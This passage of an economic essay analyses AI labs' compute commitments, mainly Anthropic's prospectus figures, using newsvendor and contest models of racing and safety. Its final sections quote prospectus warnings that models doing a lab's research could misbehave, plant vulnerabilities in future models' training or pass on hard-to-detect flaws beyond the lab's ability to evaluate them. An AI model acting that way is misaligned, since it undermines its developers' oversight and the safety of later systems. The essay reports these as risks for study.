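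The $250 billion is the sum of the slow case's $150 billion in revenue and the $100 billion reserve. More generally, a lab's bills for the year shouldn't exceed the sum of its revenue in the worst case it insists on surviving and the other money it can access. This limit doesn't depend on the research value of surplus compute.

Amodei has described Anthropic's planning in similar terms. At a conference in December 2025, he said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects faster growth about nine times out of ten, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If that estimate is right, cash reserves should push the chance of ruin well below 10%. But a 10th percentile is hard to judge from only a few years of extraordinary growth.

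The example so far leaves out research, which the lab also has to pay for. The next table uses the same three scenarios but splits the order evenly between customers and research, as in Amodei's accounts. It assigns no cash value to research.

| Total compute ordered | Slow | Middling | Fast | Average profit | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | −100 | +125 | +125 | 80 | none |
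| $300 billion | −150 | +150 | +150 | 90 | 20% |
| $1 trillion | −850 | −550 | +500 | −190 | 60% |

The lab that commits $1 trillion survives only if growth is fast. On average it has $560 billion more research compute than the lab that commits $300 billion, counting the serving capacity that customers leave unused. Each dollar of that extra compute would have to be worth 50 cents to the lab to make up the difference in average profit, and the lab would still have a 60% chance of failing before it could benefit. The table also understates what the smaller lab could earn if growth were fast, because it could move chips from research to customers and earn much more than $150 billion.

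Shareholders may still prefer the gamble. They can lose no more than they have put in, so if the lab in the first example orders $500 billion and loses $350 billion, they lose the $100 billion reserve and its creditors lose the other $250 billion. If we count only the losses that shareholders bear, the average profit from the $500 billion order is $360 billion, compared with $260 billion from the safe order. Suppliers and lenders therefore have good reason to care how much a lab orders from everyone else.

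### Demand in 2026

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he guessed that Anthropic's revenue growth would slow somewhat that year, but at first it sped up. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. That is growth of nearly 2.5 times from one quarter to the next, well above the roughly 1.8 times per quarter needed to grow tenfold in a year.

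Anthropic hadn't ordered enough compute and rented more at short notice. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the updated prospectus it filed on 2 November, shows the cost, and Rijo (2026) quotes the company's explanation in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes this mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

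Anthropic didn't disclose how much more the short-term compute cost. If it cost twice the multi-year price, Anthropic paid an extra $2.5 billion, and would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion at multi-year prices. Amodei had told Patel that labs make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. The second quarter fits this, but in the third Anthropic was short of compute and still lost money because it chose to pay the higher price.

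Its original order could still have been right. A company that plans around the 10th percentile will be short of compute most of the time and will pay extra in those years, but planning this way lets it survive the bad years.

Growth also slowed to 47% in the third quarter, which would be about 4.6-fold over a year if it continued at that rate. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals', and mentions claims that usage is seasonally weaker in those months. If he is right about the models, Anthropic could overestimate its own demand even as demand for AI as a whole keeps growing.

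### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic's November prospectus listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that a further amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

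The $900 billion in payments is spread out to 2045, so a single quarter's revenue of $17 billion is a poor comparison. The yearly averages are calculated from the amounts EconoTimes reports as due by the end of September 2027 and by the end of 2030.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
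| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, nearly as much as the first year's commitments. The amounts for 2028 to 2030 will be harder to cover. The last row is low only because Anthropic has signed little so far for the years it covers.

Among other press totals, Reuters reported at least $518 billion in September, based on a confidential draft, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) says these totals mix different dates and kinds of obligation and shouldn't be compared directly. The November total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed dollar amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

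The September draft has the clearest account of how Anthropic could get out of its contracts. The table follows the Reuters report that CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Amount in the September draft | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | not given | only if one side defaults |
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | none; Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
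| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | similar to Google's |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | through 2029 | largely cancellable on 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only if Microsoft breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |

These and more than $20 billion of capacity from the chip company AMD make up the $518 billion. About 80% of that is spending that Anthropic either can't cancel or has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The amounts have since grown. By November the Google commitment was $121.3 billion, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts Microsoft's at $44.9 billion.

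The xAI contracts, now with xAI's owner SpaceX, are worth up to $120.5 billion. Under the May 2026 agreements, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). If demand disappointed, Anthropic could give notice and owe about $3.75 billion over the notice period instead of $15 billion a year. In the newsvendor example, this cuts the loss on each excess dollar of compute to about 25 cents, which would justify buying enough to cover 89% of outcomes. But SpaceX can also end the deal, and it trains competing models at the same sites, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needed it most.

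### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI's plans are similar in size but harder to check. CNA compares Anthropic's $518 billion with Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026 alone.

OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, and Tom's Hardware reports that Altman said the listing won't happen this year. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders can't compare its yearly commitments with its revenue and reserves, as they can for Anthropic. Stargate's headline figure doesn't show how much OpenAI itself would owe in a bad year.

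### Could Anthropic pay without growing?

The best argument that Anthropic's commitments are prudent is how much cash it has. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141 billion in total and spent very little of it, and that it had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. The November share sale brought in another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private sale of shares to business partners added $26 billion. The cash, investments and proceeds from the two sales total about $237 billion before fees.

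Suppose Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at $68 billion a year, it signed no new contracts, and its other costs stayed at about $23 billion a year, roughly their third-quarter level without the donation charge. It would spend about $26 billion more than it earned in the first year and about $72 billion more in each later year. On these rough numbers, its money would last until the second half of 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, it would last until about the middle of 2029.

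The commitments are much less risky than those in Amodei's hypothetical, in which a lab fails because its growth comes one year late. Anthropic could wait several years for its growth. It also has reason to expect customers to stay, although they are free to leave at any time. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier.

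The case against is that Anthropic can't really stop signing contracts. A lab that bought no more compute would probably fall behind its rivals and lose the customers it was counting on for revenue. Understanding AI argues that Anthropic needs its yearly revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has committed. On the averages above, about $140 billion a year would cover the existing commitments for 2028 to 2030 along with other costs. That is about 2.1 times the third-quarter pace, and Anthropic has grown by more than that in a single quarter. But every new contract will raise the amount of revenue it needs.

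Anthropic's guaranteed sales are also much smaller than its guaranteed costs. Kahn reports that, as of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, which would cover less than two months of Anthropic's costs at the third-quarter rate. The company is offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments. The discounts reduce its margin but make its revenue more secure, and that revenue may be worth more to Anthropic than the same amount from customers who can leave.

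### Who loses if demand disappoints?

Anthropic has arranged some protection against a bad year, so Amodei's "no hedge on earth" isn't quite right at the scale Anthropic is actually buying. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a deal that lets Anthropic cover some of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions set in the deal, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price, so Broadcom would get $100 of shares for every $85 it was owed. Anthropic could keep its cash in a bad year, but at a high cost to its shareholders.

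Broadcom has also taken on some of the risk. In October 2026, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. The equipment might not sell for much. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that the Google-designed chips Broadcom produces are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers use them.

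Many of these companies have several roles. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic compute and are among its largest shareholders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all bought shares in the November private sale. Suppliers with so much at stake would probably rather renegotiate a contract than force their customer into bankruptcy, which makes bankruptcy less likely than the contract terms suggest.

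The same ties make the protection less reliable in a general slump. If demand for AI fell short of expectations across the industry, suppliers would be selling less to other labs when Anthropic asked them for help. Used chips would also fetch little because everyone would be selling them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

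Cash from selling shares is a better cushion than borrowed money because Anthropic doesn't have to repay it. Amodei told CNBC after the listing that he would like Anthropic to borrow as well at some point. Borrowing $100 billion would let the lab survive a larger loss in one bad year, but it would add interest and repayments to the bills Anthropic already has to pay whether or not its customers stay.

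## Why does competition push labs to commit to more?

Labs keep signing more compute contracts even though their customers can leave at short notice, which seems a good reason to sign fewer. They do so partly because what customers will pay for a model depends on what else they could buy. Patel raised this with Amodei as a problem for the whole business, saying that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins.

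TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models released within the previous six months brought in over four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue last quarter. Some of those customers would presumably have stayed with an older Claude if no new one had appeared. Stronger evidence comes from Vercel, a platform that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. In August, open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the text there, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the money. Developers seem to have given the easy work to cheap models and kept paying for the best one where quality mattered.

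Investors also react to a lab's rank. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing new financial details, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports. Lab staff often hold shares and want chips for their own experiments, so they too have reason to prefer a leading lab.

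A purchase can also hurt rivals directly when chips are scarce. Suppose three labs have 100,000 chips each and one of them buys 30,000 more. If the manufacturer can make extra chips, the buyer's share of the three labs' total rises from 33% to 39%. If the chips would otherwise have gone to the other two labs, its share rises to 43%.

### Spending as a contest

Economists often describe this kind of rivalry as a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each of *n* labs spends an amount x in pursuit of a prize worth V, and lab *i* wins with probability

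xᵢˢ / (x₁ˢ + x₂ˢ + … + xₙˢ).

The exponent s measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. At s = 0, spending makes no difference. At s = 1, a lab that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely as that rival to win, and at s = 2 it is four times as likely. The same formula works if the labs divide a market instead of competing for all of it.

The formula doesn't require the winner's model to be much better. If customers switch to a model that scores only a few index points higher, s can be high even though each extra dollar buys very little capability.

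When the labs are identical and all spend x, one more dollar raises a lab's chance by s(n − 1)/(n²x). Each lab keeps adding dollars until that extra chance, multiplied by the prize, is worth exactly a dollar. Spending per lab is then

x = sV(n − 1)/n².

With three labs, s = 1 and a prize of $2 trillion (about twice Anthropic's valuation in May), each lab spends about $444 billion. Together they spend $1.33 trillion, two-thirds of the prize. Each has a one in three chance of winning, the same as if each had spent only $1 billion.

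Patel's case for matching a rival's $1 trillion is surprisingly weak here. If two rivals spend $1 trillion each, a lab that goes from $300 billion to $1 trillion raises its chance of winning from 13% to 33%, an improvement that is worth $406 billion but costs $700 billion. The lab would do best to drop out. If the two rivals spend $300 billion each, it does best to spend about $495 billion.

With a prize of $4.5 trillion, though, the best reply is about $1 trillion in both cases. Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. If he is right, a prize of $4.5 trillion isn't outlandish, and his forecast supports Patel's side of the argument.

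The model leaves out bankruptcy, which should stop most labs well before they spend $444 billion a year. It also assumes that a losing lab gets nothing for its money, though much of that lab's compute would still earn some revenue from customers.

### What a compounding lead does to spending

We can estimate roughly how compounding changes s from the leads calculated earlier for two labs with fully automated research, one with 3.33 times the other's compute. If a lab's odds of winning are proportional to its algorithmic efficiency, s is the logarithm of the efficiency lead divided by the logarithm of 3.33.

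| Feedback loop | Richer lab's lead in efficiency | Implied s | Spending per lab, three labs and a $2 trillion prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading, after 1 year | 1.8 times | 0.5 | about $220 billion |
| Fading, after 2 years | 2.7 times | 0.8 | about $370 billion |
| Accelerating, after 1 year | 6 times | 1.5 | about $660 billion |
| Accelerating, after 2 years | 135 times | 4.1 | no stable level |

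When s is 1.5, three labs together spend as much as the prize is worth, so they expect no profit. Above 1.5, all three would lose money by spending equally, so at least one would rather drop out, and the formula for x no longer applies.

No lab has fully automated its research, and the loop is probably still too weak to accelerate by itself. But labs decide how much compute to buy based on the returns they expect. Suppose managers think there is a 20% chance that s is 1.5 and an 80% chance that it is 0.5. The average is 0.7, and the possibility of the higher value raises spending per lab by 40%, from $222 billion to $311 billion, even though managers consider that value unlikely.

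The labs may never find out whether they were right. Three labs that spend the same amount have equal chances at any value of s, so they can't learn s from the result. A lab could learn more by spending much less than its rivals for a few years, but most managers wouldn't choose to do that.

The analysis so far assumes that all three labs choose at once. If one can sign irrevocable contracts before the other two decide, it has a reason to commit to more. With s = 1 and the $2 trillion prize, its best choice is to commit $750 billion. The others then spend only $375 billion each, because spending more would cost them more than it added to their expected winnings. The first lab has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $250 billion, up from $222 billion, while each of the others expects $125 billion. This works only if rivals believe the lab can't back out. Contract terms that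 could ruin a lab in a bad year therefore also make its commitment credible, while a deal it can cancel in 90 days won't deter rivals.

### Amodei's equilibrium with profits

Amodei expects calmer competition. He told Patel that AI would settle into a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each decide how much to sell, knowing that selling more will lower the price they get on everything.

In the textbook version, demand is a straight line and price exceeds the cost of a unit by

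(a − c)/(n + 1),

where *a* is the most any customer would pay and *c* is the cost. If *a* is $9 and *c* is $1, a single firm charges $5, three firms charge $3 and ten firms charge $1.73. With three firms, competition lowers the margin but leaves a good deal of it.

Amodei compared AI to cloud computing, which has three or perhaps four large providers because entry is expensive. A newcomer with $100 billion would also need expertise that takes years to build, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. He thinks AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even within coding.

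The two economic models mostly describe different decisions. Cournot's covers what labs charge once they have AI models to sell, and the contest covers what they spend to develop one worth selling. Amodei himself expects companies to "compete to push their research budgets up". Three labs also still make profits in the contest as long as s is below 1.5. Differentiation should keep s down, because a company that prefers Claude for its code won't leave when a rival moves one index point ahead.

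Anthropic is less sure about this in its prospectus than Amodei was on the podcast. According to TechCentral.ie, the company warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow".

Patel replied that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intellectual power, which will be abundant once AI systems can do the work, and that few technologies spread as fast as better algorithms. This is a good argument against lasting profits, but it also weakens his own case for spending $1 trillion, because an advantage that reaches every rival within months is a poor reason to spend an extra $700 billion. Amodei granted that if AI models could build other models, nobody might have a protected position in any industry, but he expected that to happen well after the "country of geniuses" arrives.

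### How long does a lead last?

No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" but warned that its lead might be fleeting because Google was about to raise $80 billion for its own buildout. By September, Anthropic was releasing Opus 5.5 to keep up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

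Competition also pushes prices down, which leaves an old lead worth very little. Morningstar, an investment research company, calculates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

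Short leads make each purchase of compute less valuable in the long run, but they also mean that a lab has to keep buying to have anything to sell. By the earlier estimates, a lab with 3.33 times as much compute as a rival has a lead of four to six months. If open models trail the richer lab by four months, they are level with the poorer lab's model or slightly ahead of it. The poorer lab would then be charging for something that customers could get almost free.

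The argument that automated research will widen gaps is harder to test. A lag of four months is about 5 index points at the recent pace of 15 points a year. If AI tripled that pace, a follower could stay four months behind while the gap in capability grew to 15 points. Followers also need something to copy, and a lab can use its best model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

The record of labs catching up quickly comes from years when AI did little of the research, so it can't rule this out. But it is the only record we have, and it supports an s nearer the fading rows of the table. Anyone who justifies spending at the accelerating level is relying on a change that hasn't yet appeared in the gaps between labs.

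### What executives say about buying too little

Several heads of AI companies have said they would rather buy too much compute than too little. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a September 2025 podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow if superintelligence came early. Two months later, Sam Altman wrote on X that having too little compute was a more likely and more serious risk for OpenAI than having too much.

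Pichai has the strongest case for the claim because Alphabet can use spare data centres for search, advertising and cloud customers, as he pointed out on the call. Meta's large advertising business could absorb the losses from a mistake. OpenAI has less to fall back on, and Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI.

None of the three executives said how much worse it is to buy too little compute than too much, which makes their statements hard to use. By the newsvendor rule, if a dollar too little costs ten times as much as a dollar too much, a company should buy enough compute for 91% of outcomes, which is a lot but still a limit. The executives were also defending spending plans to the people who pay for them, so they were unlikely to say they were buying too much.

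Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some of his rivals "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were doing things because they sounded cool. He also said that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to the biggest players, so a careful lab and a careless one may order similar amounts of compute.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its successors

In its prospectus, where it had to be more exact, Anthropic states that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That research includes its safety research. The company warns that if the models misbehaved in this work, they could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models".

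Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that, with AI contributing to its research, progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The company adds that a model could pass on its flaws to the models it helps build, in ways "difficult to detect or remediate" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

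Anthropic concedes that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with labs that accept fewer limits (quoted by TechCentral.ie). In the September draft, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

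Mowshowitz's reading, that Anthropic expects to lose unless AI improves AI, goes further than these sentences do. But they show that the company sees slower capability gains as a commercial risk and lists its own caution as one possible cause. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that safety might not keep up.

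### The cost to safety

The time a lab spends on careful testing lowers its rank. At 15 index points a year, a lab that spends two extra months testing a model gives up about 2.5 points. At the slope of 6.5, it would need about 47% more training compute to make up the difference. A lab that can't afford the extra compute has to accept a lower rank or test less.

Safety research also competes for chips. Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in a sample week in July, according to Wang and Soni. One week at one lab doesn't establish much, and the figure depends on what counts as safety. Anthropic told investors that it has to divide limited funds among compute, staff and safety, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

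In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how a race affects such choices. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1. Taking more care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus q. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which is safe with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

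A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team balances the value of a safer AI against the greater chance of losing, and settles on

q = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and three teams choose 0.33. Halving the enmity among the three teams raises their safety level to 0.67. More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more, relative to cutting corners, in deciding who wins the race.

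When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its gap Δ over the team in second place:

q = Δ/e.

The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses Δ/e, overtaking is not worth the extra danger to the second team. Among three teams with μ = 1, the gap Δ averages 0.25, so at full enmity (e = 1) the average safety level is also 0.25, lower than the 0.33 they choose in ignorance. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found it surprising that information makes the race more dangerous.

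This is rather grim for a spending contest, because labs that match each other's budgets shrink the gap between them, and with no gap the leader's safety level is zero. A lab with $1 trillion could take more care if its rival had only $300 billion. A safety-minded lab could use that to argue for buying a large lead, but the argument holds only until its rivals spend as much.

The percentages don't carry over to real labs, because the model assumes a single race with a single winner, that each added bit of safety slows a lab by the same amount, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Real labs release AI models every few months and can lose customers after an incident. Anthropic says in its filing that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems. That seems likely for everyday reliability, which customers can notice, but much less likely for rare catastrophes that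 mostly harm people with no connection to the lab. Anthropic warns, in a passage Nolan quotes, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such a catastrophe.

### Proposals to pace development

Labs could escape the contest by agreeing to spend less. The table shows what happens if the three labs in the example with s = 1 and a $2 trillion prize agree to halve their spending.

| What the labs do | Lab | Spending | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
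|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | each lab | $444 billion | 33% | $222 billion |
| All three halve their spending | each lab | $222 billion | 33% | $444 billion |
| One lab breaks the agreement | the cheat | $498 billion | 53% | $559 billion |
| One lab breaks the agreement | each of the others | $222 billion | 24% | $249 billion |
| One lab halves its spending alone | that lab | $222 billion | 20% | $178 billion |

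If every lab halves its commitment, each lab's expected profit doubles, but any one lab can gain another $115 billion by cheating. A lab that halves its commitment while the others don't loses only $44 billion in expected profit, but its chance of winning falls from 33% to 20%. A lab that believes it would be the safest winner might care more about that lower chance than about the lost profit.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own lab, xAI, that July. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the proposed pause a terrible idea. He saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, which he also opposed.

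Amodei made a different proposal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Musk echoed the call, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic released its new Opus model ten days after the essay.

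The release is consistent with what Amodei proposed, though it looks bad. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In the table, a lab in that position would sign an agreement to halve spending but wouldn't halve its spending alone. The evaluators may be the most useful part of the plan, because an agreement can't last long without some way to catch cheating.

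Labs sometimes hold back on their own. The week the draft prospectus leaked, OpenAI withheld a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations. It gave up some sales and perhaps some standing among labs, but withholding a release doesn't reduce what a lab spends on research.

Some analysts told Wang and Soni that no leading lab would slow down if doing so gave rivals an advantage. Open models strengthen this objection. They lag the leading models by four months on average, so a six-month pause that only the leading labs observed could let open developers catch up, including Chinese ones such as Moonshot. The reply is that followers learn a good deal from the leaders, so they would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

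If labs paused releases but kept buying chips and doing research, they would end the pause with much better models and release them all at once. An agreement to limit compute would avoid this, but a lab that has already signed its contracts must pay for chips it has promised not to use. Limiting next year's orders would be much cheaper than idling this year's data centres. Any such agreement between competitors might also need government approval under antitrust law.

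Shareholders are less of an obstacle to slowing down at Anthropic than at most listed companies. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects against its investors' profits, and a company owned by its founders holds 50.1% of the general votes, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The founders could choose to slow down and accept a lower share price, but they couldn't make OpenAI or Google slow down too.

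Since October, Anthropic has amended its prospectus to warn investors that future models may soon reach its internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company has not found that any current model crosses the threshold, but it admits that it has not always noticed immediately when development sped up.

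Anthropic also said it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It is considering a change to its safety policy that would keep people in control of that work. Human checks would lengthen each round of improvement, so a rival that skipped them could train its next model sooner.
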